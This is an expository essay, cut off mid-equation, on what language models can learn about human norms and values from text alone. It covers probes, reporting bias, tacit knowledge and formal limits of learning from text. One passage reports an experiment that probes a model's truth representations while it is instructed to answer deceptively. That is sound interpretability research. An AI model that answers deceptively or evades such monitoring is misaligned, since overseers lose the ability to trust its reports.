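# How much of human reasoning can be learned from text, and what that means for teaching AI human values

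## The question and the terms it needs

A language model is a neural network that engineers train to predict the next piece of a text. No language model has attended a job interview, but one can give a sensible answer about how rude it would be to sing there. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked models questions like this in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*. They paired 37 everyday behaviours, including singing, with 15 situations, including job interviews, and asked models to rate on a scale from 0 to 9 how appropriate Americans would find each pair.

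A model may need to have learned very little to answer. It may have stored a sentence from some web page advising people never to sing at a job interview. Or it may have learned a rule of thumb that loud, playful behaviour doesn't suit formal occasions, which would also cover whistling in church. A person would probably give a fuller reason, that the interviewer is deciding whether to trust the candidate with work, and singing suggests that the candidate doesn't take the decision seriously. Any of these would produce the same low number.

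It also matters what the model learned from. The obvious sources are etiquette columns, novels and forum posts about embarrassing moments, but the developer may also have trained the model on photographs of interviews or paid people to give its ruder answers lower ratings. In that case, text explains only part of what the model learned. The same doubts about what a model learned, and from what, arise for colours, causes and other people's beliefs. They matter most for human values, because people may one day rely on AI systems to act on those values.

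### Learning by prediction

Before training starts, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model takes in the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training compares this forecast with the token that actually follows in the text, and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that fix how it computes) so that the actual token would have received a higher probability. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook for graduate students, write the quantity that training pushes upwards as

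L = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

Here uᵢ is the token at position i, k is the number of earlier tokens the model can take into account, and Θ stands for the parameters. Suppose the text includes this invented sentence: "She burst into song halfway through the interview, and the panel stared at her in disbelief." If the model gives "disbelief" a probability of 0.2, that position adds log 0.2, about −1.6, to the sum. If further training raises the probability to 0.5, the position adds about −0.7. The formula doesn't refer to manners, but a model that has captured something about interviews will rank "disbelief" above "gratitude" here and score better as a result.

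This objective defines success but leaves open how the network achieves it. A model might predict the right token because it has memorised a phrase or because it understands why interviews are formal, and its score is the same if it gives that token the same probability. Some argue that a system with such a simple objective can only be memorising patterns in its training data. Keller and Eisenmann reply that this misunderstands optimisation, and they seem right on that narrow point. But a good score doesn't prove that a model understands, so other evidence is needed to tell understanding from memorisation.

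Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model does nothing but predict text. The text might include a crawl of the web, an encyclopedia, a library of books and a store of computer code, trillions of tokens in all. A base model is a model that has had only pretraining. If asked "Is it rude to sing at a job interview?", it may well continue with another question, since questions on the web often come in lists. That makes base models awkward to test, but a researcher can give the model the words "Singing at a job interview is" and compare the probabilities of "inappropriate" and "polite" as the next word. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that a base model can fail a test because it can't answer in the required format, even though the probabilities it assigns to the possible completions show that it has the ability being tested.

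Post-training is the later training that turns a base model into something people can use. Developers might show the model thousands of questions with good answers, so that it responds to a question about interviews with an answer instead of another question. They also have people compare pairs of answers. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer people prefer, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Sometimes another AI system rates the answers instead, or the developer writes down principles for the model to follow. For mathematics and programming, developers can also use a verifiable reward, which means that an automatic check, such as a program's tests, decides whether the answer is right.

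### Three senses of "recovered"

Suppose a model rates singing at a job interview at 1 out of 9, and people give it about the same rating. Whether the model has recovered the norm from text depends on what "recovered" means. In the weakest sense, the norm is *predicted*, meaning that the model's answers match people's answers. The norm is *represented* if the model's internals also carry the structure behind the answers, such as a distinction between formal and informal occasions. It is *used* if this structure guides what the model does. Van Duijn and colleagues draw nearly the same distinctions when they sort evidence about machine cognition into behavioural, representational and mechanistic.

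A system can have one of the three without the others. A table listing the average human rating for each of the survey's 555 pairs would predict the survey perfectly but represent nothing about interviews or singing. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) make the same point about tic-tac-toe in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* A program could predict every board position by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, but it would be unhelpful to call that table a model of the game. The survey table can't predict ratings for cases it doesn't contain, such as humming at an interview, or singing at one for a job in an opera chorus.

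Unlike the table, a network might internally separate formal occasions from informal ones, yet not use that distinction when it rates singing in a job interview. It might instead give low ratings to any two things that seldom occur together in print, and "sing" seldom occurs near "job interview". The rating of 1 would be right, but deleting the distinction would not change it. If the network did use the distinction, changing the internal marker from "formal" to "informal" without changing the words of the question should raise the rating.

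Even that would show use in only one task. A model might use the formality of the occasion when asked for a rating but not when writing a cover letter.

### What a probe can and cannot show

Researchers mostly use probes to look for information inside a model. A probe is a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it turns input into output. To build one for the interview case, a researcher could write a thousand short scenes, half of formal occasions and half of informal ones, run each through the model, and record the activations at a middle layer as a list of numbers, h. The probe learns a list of weights, w, one for each number in h, and classifies a scene as formal when the weighted sum w·h passes a threshold. If it also classifies new scenes correctly, the activations contain information about the formality of the occasion that a weighted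 sum can extract.

The simplicity is there for a reason. A powerful enough classifier might work out the formality by itself from traces of the original words, and its success would then reflect the probe more than the model. Researchers guard against this with control tasks, which *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes: they assign random labels to words and see whether the probe can learn those too. A probe that does well on random labels is memorising. Li and colleagues add another check, which is to try an equally simple classifier on the model's input. Plain counts of which words occur near which others already give a rough map of relations such as that between a country and its capital, so finding the map inside a network may show little about what the network learned. (It does show that the information was in the text, which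 is worth having for other reasons.)

Even if a probe passes both checks, we don't yet know whether the model uses the information the probe found. We can split the network at the middle layer, so that the first half, f₁, turns the text into activations Z, and the second half, f₂, turns Z into an answer. The probe is a function of Z and doesn't involve f₂. Li and colleagues imagine that Z has two parts, Z₁ and Z₂, where Z₁ contains the interesting information but f₂ uses only Z₂. The probe would then work perfectly, even though the information it finds has no effect on the model's answers.

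A language model can represent information that its answers don't reflect. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers disturbed a model's activations while it processed a short list of sentences, then tested whether the model could report where the disturbance was. A probe could recover the location even when the model's own report was wrong.

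To show that a network uses information in its activations, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the network's behaviour changes too. Li and colleagues describe a classic case from 2017, in which Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found one neuron whose activity tracked whether the review was favourable. The network wrote negative text when they fixed the neuron's value at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one. A later paper questioned how large a part the neuron plays in the network's predictions, though Li and colleagues consider its results unclear. In any case, the neuron governed the tone of the output without determining each next character, and in a large network such partial control may be the most one can hope for.

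A more recent experiment measured the gap between what a probe detects and what drives behaviour. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) applied a published probe for truth to Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small model from Google, while the model judged factual statements under instructions to answer deceptively. They split the activations into 16,384 features and ranked them by how closely each lined up with the probe, then separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings. Deleting features that ranked high on both flipped 13% to 27% of answers, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting an equal number that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and deleting a random set flipped 1%.

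The headline result slightly overstates the contrast. When Tiwari and colleagues repeated the experiment with five random seeds, the shared features flipped 10.5% of answers and the probe-only features 5.9%, or 12.2% and 8.5% on held-out data. So features that matter mainly to the probe still affect the model's answers, and the experiment covers only one small model on one narrow task. But the shared features had the larger effect every time, and nobody could have predicted that from the probe's accuracy.

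Most claims about what models have learned lack this kind of evidence. Interventions require access to a model's weights, and van Duijn and colleagues note that this mostly restricts them to small models and narrow tasks. Anyone can ask a leading chatbot about singing at interviews, but few people outside the company that built it can alter its internal representations.

### Why "text alone" needs care

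A text-only learner, in the strict sense, is a system that learns only from written language, with no images, actions or human ratings. The leading models of 2026 are not text-only learners. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images, and includes preference data from reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, whose pretraining data included images, audio and video and whose post-training data included human preferences. OpenAI lists its users and human trainers among the data sources for GPT-5.5, and it trains its reasoning models by reinforcement learning.

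Some recent models are described as learning only from text. NVIDIA, for example, lists text as the only type of training data for one model in its catalogue, with more than 20 trillion tokens. Such a description doesn't make a model a text-only learner in the strict sense, because a model that processes only text can still learn from raters' judgments or the results of automatic checks.

This matters for the interview case. Strimling and colleagues attribute the models' abilities to statistical learning over language alone, but they tested commercial chatbots such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had been through post-training. If raters had marked down tactless answers, some of the models' tact may have come from the raters, and an experiment on finished chatbots can't separate that from what the models learned from text.

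Base models and text-only models therefore give cleaner evidence, especially when they succeed. If a model trained only on text can do something, the information it needed must have been in the text. A failure could mean that the text lacked the information or that the model was too small to extract it, and many of the text-only models whose internals researchers have studied are small or old by the standards of 2026. A chatbot's successes don't show where its knowledge came from, but its failures are informative because even the extra training didn't help.

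Base models also learn less purely from human text than they used to. Keller and Eisenmann cite an estimate, based on vocabulary, that language models had processed a tenth of the scientific abstracts published in 2024. A base model trained on recent writing therefore learns partly from the output of chatbots that human raters shaped. Anthropic also deliberately adds synthetic data, some of it from models that work with images as well as text. An older base model, from before chatbots were common, avoids most of this but is weaker.

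The distinction matters for value learning, in which an AI system infers what people value from evidence and acts on it, instead of having the values written down by hand. If text conveys most of what people care about, a model has already learned this material before post-training, and the ratings mainly have to get the model to use it. If text omits or distorts a good deal, the ratings have to supply what is missing, and a few thousand raters are a limited source for that. In either case, someone has to show that the evidence is enough to determine what people value, and that a system that can state those values will also act on them.

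## What people write down and what they leave out

How much a model has to learn in post-training depends on what writers leave out. Suppose a woman writes to a friend about an ordinary job interview. She says that it went well and that the panel asked why she left her last job. She doesn't mention that she kept her shoes on or that she didn't sing. If a model were trained on a million such letters, its training data would contain almost nothing about singing at interviews, even though every writer knew not to do it.

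### What the reader already knows

The philosopher Paul Grice explained omissions like these in 1975. He proposed that people in conversation cooperate by following a few maxims, mostly without thinking about them. The maxim of quantity is to give as much information as the listener needs and no more. The maxim of relation is to say only what is relevant to the conversation. The friend already knows that candidates don't sing, so writing "I didn't sing" would break both. It would also mislead the friend, who would assume that singing had been a real possibility and wonder why.

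Researchers can measure what people leave out of image captions by comparing the captions with the pictures. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, point out that someone who photographs a crowd is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to count the 37 people in it. In a collection of about two billion web captions, they estimated that only 0.1% described where one thing was relative to another, and 0.1% said something was absent.

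People can put such facts into words, but they leave them out because nobody has asked for them. Kamath and colleagues gave people the same 100 photographs with different instructions. Under the instructions of an older captioning project, 2 of the 100 captions contained a negation and 2 described what came before or after the scene. When Kamath and colleagues asked for this information, the counts rose to 52 and 44.

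Adding more captions of the usual kind didn't fill the gap. Across 32 versions of OpenCLIP, a model that matches images with captions, more data and computing power didn't improve results on left and right or before and after, and improved them very little on negation. Those models are old now, and some commercial models did much better on the same tests. OpenAI's o1 scored 97.6% on position, though only 64.7% on negation, which people find trivial. The developers of these commercial models haven't published what they trained on, so they may have paid people to write down the missing facts. Captions are also an extreme case, because the reader can usually see the picture, so they can leave out more than a letter to a friend who wasn't there.

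### What is worth mentioning

People also write about some events far more readily than others. Reporting bias is the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, measured it in roughly a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. People wrote "was late" fifteen times as often as "was on time", and they mentioned someone's eyes about 390 times as often as someone's spleen. Their figures for crashes allow a comparison with official statistics:

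| Vehicle | US crashes in 2006 | Mentions of crashes in the web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Aeroplane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The web text covers more than one country and one year, so only the differences between the rows in the last column mean much. They are enormous. If n is how often something happens and r is the average number of mentions each occurrence gets, the number of mentions is

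m = n × r

and a learner that only counts words observes m. Unless it has some independent idea of r, it can't tell a common event that people rarely mention from a rare one that they mention every time.

Rarity doesn't explain all of r. Gordon and Van Durme note that people report what they care about even when it is unsurprising, such as the houses a forest fire destroyed, and leave out unusual things that don't matter, such as a scratch on the left bicep. The rate also varies by genre. A sports page and a business newspaper would give a learner quite different ideas of how people spend their time.

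Writers reveal much of what they take for granted. "Both my legs hurt" makes sense only if people normally have two legs. In "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break", the word "but" shows that the writer expected it to break. Omissions can also carry information. In *Inverting Grice's Maxims to Learn Rules from Natural Language Extractions*, Sorower, Dietterich and colleagues (2011) assume that writers mention only what a reader needs to draw the right conclusions. If a news story calls a woman a Canadian citizen and doesn't mention her birthplace, she probably comes from Canada, because the writer would have told us if she came from Egypt. A learner that models the writer this way can recover facts that no sentence states, though there are formal limits on how much meaning any learner can recover from text alone.

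Language models do more than count words, so researchers had to test whether the models inherit the bias. In 2020 Shwartz and Choi found that the models of the time were better than raw word counts at judging common but unmentioned events, but overestimated very rare ones. In 2021 Paik and colleagues found that models' guesses about the colours of 521 everyday objects matched the colours people write about more closely than they matched people's judgments of the objects' colours.

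There is little newer evidence on text. *Estimating Commonsense Plausibility through Semantic Shifts* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both overestimated how likely a sheep is to be black. "Black sheep" is an idiom, and writers seldom mention that a sheep is white. This suggests that the bias persisted through a large increase in scale, but it is a single example from models several generations old, so it doesn't show how often the models of late 2026 make such mistakes. Researchers may also have corrected part of the bias themselves. Kamath and colleagues credit the large collections of common-sense statements that researchers built for this purpose with giving models what ordinary text lacked.

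### Skills that resist description

Some knowledge stays out of text even when the writer wants to share it. In the 1940s the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is the case. He argued that knowing how can't consist in consulting rules, because a person can consult a rule well or badly, and if doing it well required another rule, the rules would never end. An experienced interviewer may be able to tell a nervous candidate from an evasive one within a minute, but she couldn't write a handbook that would make a beginner as good at it.

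Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, called such knowledge tacit and summed it up in the phrase "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was cycling. To stay upright, a cyclist steers into each fall, along a curve whose sharpness depends on the speed. Most cyclists don't know they do this, and learning the formula for the curve doesn't help anyone to ride. But Polanyi was able to write the rule down, so knowledge that is tacit for everyone who has the skill may still be in a physics book. A text-only learner can find the rule there, but it won't find the practised adjustment of hands and balance.

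Trying to put a skill into words can even interfere with it. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reviews experiments in which witnesses watched a video of a crime, described the culprit's face, and then tried to pick him out of a line-up. In a replication across 22 laboratories, those who had described the face after a 20-minute delay made 16 percentage points fewer correct identifications than those who hadn't described it. With different timing, the drop was only 4 points. A description can capture what someone knows so poorly that giving it impairs that knowledge.

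### Reasons that are not the causes

Writers also explain their own judgments, but these explanations may be false. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which each participant watched one of two filmed interviews with the same teacher, who spoke English with a European accent. He was warm and enthusiastic in one interview, and rigid and distrustful of his students in the other. Participants rated how likeable he was, and then his appearance, mannerisms and accent, which were essentially the same in both films.

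Most people who saw the warm version found the man's accent, looks and mannerisms attractive, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. His warmth or coldness had affected how they judged these traits, but when Nisbett and Wilson asked, participants in both groups strongly denied it. Those who had seen the cold version claimed the reverse, that the traits had made them dislike him. A student who wrote "I couldn't stand him, mostly because of the accent" would have been sincere but had cause and effect the wrong way round.

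In several other experiments, Nisbett and Wilson described the set-up to people who hadn't taken part, and these outsiders predicted much the same influences as the participants had wrongly reported. Both groups seem to have drawn on shared ideas about what usually affects people. A model that learns from written explanations would learn these ideas too, and could then predict very well what reasons people will give without having learned what influenced them. The moral reasons people give after the fact may also differ from what influenced them.

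Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and they acknowledged that their studies couldn't show that people are never right. Later work has found introspection to be more accurate. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues had participants make 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, that varied on nine attributes such as size and traffic noise. Participants then said how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained their choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but leaving them out lowered the correlations only to 0.75 and 0.82. These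 results are within or above the range of 0.40 to 0.70 that *Parental rights or parental wrongs* (2024) gives as typical of earlier research.

The two sets of findings may differ because they concern different kinds of influence. Morris and colleagues asked about attributes that participants had in front of them and were deliberately weighing. The teacher's warmth affected ratings of his accent without anybody treating it as a reason. If so, people's written reasons are a fair guide to what they deliberately weigh, but they tend to miss influences that people would never think to cite.

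### Reasoning without words

A more radical worry is that much thinking never takes the form of language. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) draws on evidence from brain scans and from aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. The scans show a network of areas, mostly on the left side, that responds when people read, listen, speak or write, but stays largely quiet while they do arithmetic, follow computer code or think about what someone else believes. Some people with severe aphasia can barely understand or produce a sentence, yet they can solve mathematical problems and work out causes.

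Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, extended this to logic. In one task, participants saw one list of numbers turn into another, such as [5, 7] into [7, 5, 7], and had to work out the rule. The language network responded little or not at all to the reasoning in this task, or to the reasoning needed to judge whether a conclusion followed from its premises. Two people with severe aphasia, who did no better than chance at understanding sentences, also worked out rules of this kind and scored 26 and 25 out of 30 on puzzles with patterns of shapes. The evidence is a little weaker for deduction than for finding rules, because the purest test of deduction uses sentences and the patients couldn't take it.

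Some researchers don't accept that reasoning is separate from language. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015) compared 37 stroke patients with aphasia and 23 without. On a task that required putting pictures in order to tell a story, the patients with aphasia scored 35% and the others 61%. On spotting what was missing from a picture, which takes less reasoning, the scores were 49% and 69%, a difference that was no longer significant after the researchers allowed for age, education, time since the stroke and the size of the injury. But the raw gaps on the two tasks were not very different, at 26 and 20 points. The injuries of the patients with aphasia were also over four times as large on average, and may have reached neighbouring areas that support reasoning. Even a few adults who reason well without language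 are enough to show that it is possible, whatever the correlation across patients, though language may still make some reasoning easier. These adult cases don't settle whether children need language to *learn* to reason.

If Fedorenko and colleagues are right, a transcript of someone's inner speech would miss much of their reasoning, but text can still contain the results of that reasoning. The mathematician Henri Poincaré recalled that, as he stepped onto a bus, he suddenly saw that certain transformations he had been using were identical with those of non-Euclidean geometry. He had no idea where the thought came from, and readers can't recover the process from his papers, but they can check the result and build on it. Programming is a clearer example. Understanding code hardly engages the language network, yet programs are text, and models train on vast amounts of them.

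Fedorenko and colleagues hold that language transformed our species by passing acquired knowledge from one generation to the next, which is nearly the opposite of saying that knowledge stays in non-verbal parts of the brain. People do tend to leave out how they reached a conclusion, including their failed attempts, which Xie and Alanwar note that research papers omit.

### What only writing records

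Text is sometimes better evidence than behaviour of why people don't do something. Someone who watched a thousand job interviews with the sound off would see that no candidate sang, but she couldn't tell whether they thought singing would be rude or had never thought of it. She might find out by reading a careers adviser's handout, or an argument between two managers over whether a candidate's joke had gone too far.

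Grice's maxims help to explain why such writing exists. How much a writer needs to say depends on what the reader knows, so someone explaining interviews to school-leavers or recent immigrants has to spell out what the woman in the opening example could leave unsaid to her friend. In a dispute, each side also has to state assumptions that the other doesn't share. A correction records both a mistake and what was wrong with it. Reporting bias distorts how often things appear in text, but even something rarely mentioned may appear thousands of times.

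Morris and colleagues found evidence that people's words can add to what we learn from their behaviour. They showed each participant in a second group all the choices someone in the first group had made, and paid them to work out how that person had decided. These observers were less accurate than the people who had made the choices. The researchers' models could recover how each person had decided from the choices alone, but this took 100 carefully varied decisions per person. Hardly anybody leaves such a record of what they value, but many people have written down their reasons for a choice, such as turning down a flat.

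People leave some knowledge unstated even when they teach or argue, because no pupil asks about it and no opponent denies it. Gordon and Van Durme list knowledge that people pick up before they can talk, or are perhaps born with: solid objects keep their shape, nobody can grab what is out of reach, and people do things for reasons. A text-only learner has to infer such knowledge from what writers presuppose, or get it from the few people whose work is to state it, such as philosophers and psychologists who study infants.

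## What a perfect reader of text could recover in theory

A perfect reader of text has read everything people have ever written and knows exactly how likely any sentence is to follow any other, but has never seen a colour or been to a job interview. Theorists have tried to work out what such a reader could learn. Their results matter for real language models because the perfect reader is an upper limit. No amount of extra text or computing power will let a model recover something from text that the perfect reader can't, and a real model may still miss things that the perfect reader could recover.

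### Words and their neighbours

Much of the case for optimism rests on the distributional hypothesis, the idea that a word's meaning can be learned from the contexts where it occurs. The linguist Zellig Harris set it out in 1954, and in 1957 J. R. Firth wrote the sentence that became its slogan, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps."

Some invented counts show how this works. Suppose we go through a collection of letters and count how often three words occur near "suit", "late" and "blanket":

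| | suit | late | blanket |
|---|---|---|---|
| interview | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| funeral | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| picnic | 0 | 6 | 8 |

We can compare two rows by their cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of the rows' lengths. A row's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which is 10 for all three rows here. The similarity is (8×6 + 6×8 + 0×0)/100 = 0.96 for "interview" and "funeral", and 0.36 for "interview" and "picnic". By this measure, interviews are more like funerals than picnics. A learner that had read about somebody whistling at a funeral and getting angry looks would therefore have some reason to expect the same at an interview.

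But nothing in the table shows that people wear suits. Adding columns for other words that occur near "suit", such as "trousers" and "ironed", would help, but those are words too. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, whose argument Xie and Alanwar summarise, compared a system that has only words to someone learning Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more symbols. He concluded that symbols need grounding, a link to the things or sensations they refer to.

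### The octopus argument

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied this worry to language models in 2020 with a thought experiment. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which, though it has never seen anything on land. It then cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the islanders. It may get by in small talk, but when the other islander writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus has no idea what to suggest.

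The argument contains two claims. The first is that a learner that has only words can't learn meaning, because meaning is a link between words and something outside language, such as what the speaker is trying to get across. This is close to true by definition. The second, bolder claim is that the octopus couldn't even give the right answers, which doesn't follow from any definition.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the definition. They argue that a concept's meaning comes largely from its relations to other concepts. van Duijn and colleagues give "justice", "prime number" and "quark" as examples of concepts that people don't ground directly in perception. What someone knows about prime numbers is mostly a set of relations, such as the fact that 7 is divisible only by 1 and itself, and text contains many of them. On this view, anyone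 who wants to know whether a model has meanings has to examine how its internal states relate to one another, because its training data can't settle the question.

This works better for "prime number" than for "bear". Xie and Alanwar cite an objection from Lake and Murphy, who accept that models built on word contexts come close to people's judgments of which words are similar, but argue that these models lack the perceptual content, goals and beliefs that words carry. Mandelkern and Linzen offered a different reply in 2024, which also applies to words like "bear". People can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without any contact with it because they belong to a community with a history of using the name. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had made a similar point about people who can't tell an elm from a beech but still use "elm" correctly, since other speakers can tell. A model trained on the community's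 writing might inherit reference in the same way if learning from a community's texts is enough to join it, which is doubtful.

Neither reply gets the islander away from the bear. How little the octopus has read matters more for that. Two islanders' small talk contains hardly anything about bears, whereas the perfect reader knows every hunting manual and every account of an attack. It could pass on good advice whether or not we call this understanding. Researchers disagree about whether we should. In a 2022 survey that van Duijn and colleagues cite, about half of the researchers in language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense. Potts, Icard and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, found no decisive reason to think such models could never understand language, but no decisive reason to be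 sure they could either.

### Learning from assertions

*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) puts the bolder claim in mathematical terms for programming languages, where the value of an expression is easier to pin down than the meaning of a sentence. Source code doesn't usually come with its output, but programmers write checks. For example, a program might set x to 3 and then assert that x equals 3. Since programmers mostly assert what they expect to be true, a reader of enough code could learn the values of expressions from these assertions. A sentence like "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" provides similar evidence in English.

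Merrill and colleagues gave their imaginary learner more help than any text would. The learner can ask whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, and it always gets a true answer. It must then turn each expression into a representation. A second program, which can't ask questions, must tell from the representations whether two expressions are equal in any context where both make sense.

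The learner can succeed if every expression has the same value wherever it appears, as in simple arithmetic. Given "2+6", it goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and checks whether each one equals "2+6". It stops at the first match, "8", and records that string's position in the list. "4+4" also leads to "8" and gets the same position, so the second program only has to compare two positions.

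The method breaks down when an expression's value depends on its context. Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of languages, each with a hidden threshold that may be infinite. Every program in a language contains a number n and checks whether n is below that language's threshold. The learner has to determine whether this check is always true. If the check is true for 10, 1,000 and 1,000,000, the threshold could be infinite or it could be 1,000,001. The learner has to stop testing at some point, and a finite threshold just above the largest number it tested will fit all the results. No procedure can therefore be right about every language in the family.

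The proof is correct, but I doubt that it reveals much about text in particular.

The learner fails because no finite set of examples settles an infinite number of cases. Somebody who ran the programs would fail for the same reason, since each run also gives the answer for only one n. A manual could help by stating the threshold. Merrill and colleagues note that the problem also becomes easy once n has a maximum. If n can't exceed a million, the learner can find the threshold in about 20 questions by repeatedly halving the range. The researchers prove nothing about natural languages, but they expect these to be harder, because the truth of an English sentence often depends on the state of the world as well as on the surrounding words.

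Their definition also allows no mistakes, and an older result shows how much that can matter. In 1967, E. Mark Gold proved that a learner who sees only grammatical sentences can't in general be sure of arriving at the right grammar. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, recount that results became more encouraging when researchers asked whether a learner could find the probabilities of sentences, as language models do, instead of the exact grammar.

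### Reading entailment off probabilities

Those probabilities contain information about meaning. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is. For example, "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat". *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) showed how the perfect reader might detect entailment without knowing what a cat is.

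The first case is a speaker who picks sentences at random from everything they believe. After saying "I have two cats", such a speaker is exactly as likely to say "I have a cat" as to repeat "I have two cats", because everyone who believes the first sentence also believes the second. "I have a dog" is less likely, since only some people with two cats also have a dog. Comparing these probabilities is therefore enough to tell whether one sentence entails another.

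Nobody talks like that, so Merrill and colleagues moved on to speakers who follow Grice's maxims and avoid telling listeners what they already know. If such a speaker believes w and has said x, the probability of saying y next is

p(y | x, w) ∝ exp(α·I(y | x; w) − c(y))

where I is the information that y adds for someone who has heard x, c(y) is the cost of saying y, such as its length, and α is the weight the speaker gives to information. For these speakers, the test for whether x entails y is

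p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

Here xy means x followed by y, and $ marks the end of the text. The right-hand side compares saying y twice with saying it once and stopping. The repetition adds no information, so this ratio reflects only the effort of saying y. If y also adds no information after x, the two sides are equal.

Suppose that after "I have a cat" people stop 20% of the time and repeat the sentence 0.02% of the time, so the ratio of repeating to stopping is 0.001. After "I have two cats" they stop 30% of the time and add "I have a cat" 0.03% of the time. The ratio is again 0.001, so the test detects entailment. After "I have a dog" they stop 20% of the time and add "I have a cat" 2% of the time. That ratio is 0.1, because having a cat is new information.

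The original theorem was slightly too strong. If we take the logarithm of each side and subtract, entailment gives a score of zero, new information raises the score and contradiction lowers it. These last two effects can cancel, so a sentence that nearly contradicts the one before it can also score zero, according to an erratum to the paper. The perfect reader would therefore sometimes mistake a near-contradiction for an entailment.

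A bigger problem for ordinary readers is that most sentences appear too rarely for their probability to be measured by counting. Merrill and colleagues estimated that the test would need about 10¹⁰ sentences of text to work on four-word sentences, roughly what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. For ten-word sentences it would need about 10¹⁷, ten million times as many. A language model can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, but Merrill and colleagues doubted that the models of 2022 could do so accurately enough.

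They also proved a more general result that doesn't depend on Grice. An ideal reader can recover a relation between the meanings of sentences if and only if every difference in that relation changes the probability of at least one text. So if two accounts of what people mean predict exactly the same writing, no reader can choose between them. The proof doesn't provide a method for recovering these relations, and there may be no practical one.

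### What happened with real models

Two years later, in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried the entailment test on real models, including GPT-2 and several versions of Llama. They used four large collections of sentence pairs that crowd workers helped build. The scores separated entailed pairs from the rest much better than chance, though far from perfectly, and models that predicted text better generally did better on the test.

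In theory, a sentence that follows logically from the previous one should be unusually rare, but in the models' estimates it was unusually likely. Merrill and colleagues therefore had to reverse the sign of the test's score on all four broad collections, although the theoretical direction held for sentences built around "and" and "or".

People repeat themselves much more than the theory assumes. Merrill and colleagues searched books, news, reviews and other web text, and found that between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences followed logically from the five sentences before them. Speakers who always avoided redundancy would produce fewer than one such sentence in 20,000. Some of the redundant sentences added emphasis. One reviewer, for example, complained that his beer came with a lemon, then wrote "Not an orange- a lemon." Others summed up an argument or drew its conclusion. A conclusion may be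 easier to take in after the reasons for it, which would make people more willing to state it even when it adds nothing new. Merrill and colleagues think this might explain the reversal, though they can't rule out that the models misjudge the probabilities.

The models' probabilities did carry information about entailment, but the Gricean theory of how writers put it there was wrong, and anyone relying on that theory would have interpreted the probabilities backwards. A language model doesn't need the theory, because it learns from what people actually write. The experiment used only the models' output probabilities, so it doesn't show that the models represent entailment internally or use it when they reason.

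### What one utterance leaves open

Entailment concerns what sentences mean in general, while Cheng and Cotterell ask what a particular speaker means on a particular occasion. In an example they borrow from Wittgenstein, a builder shouts "Slab!" and his coworker understands that he should bring one, which he couldn't work out from the word alone.

Their model has three main variables. M is the meaning the speaker intends, U is the utterance, and C is the context, which includes everything apart from the utterance itself: who is speaking, what they can both see, and what they said earlier. The uncertainty about M that remains once we know U is the conditional entropy H(M|U), which we can measure in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. This uncertainty splits into two parts:

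H(M|U) = H(M|U,C) + I(M;C|U)

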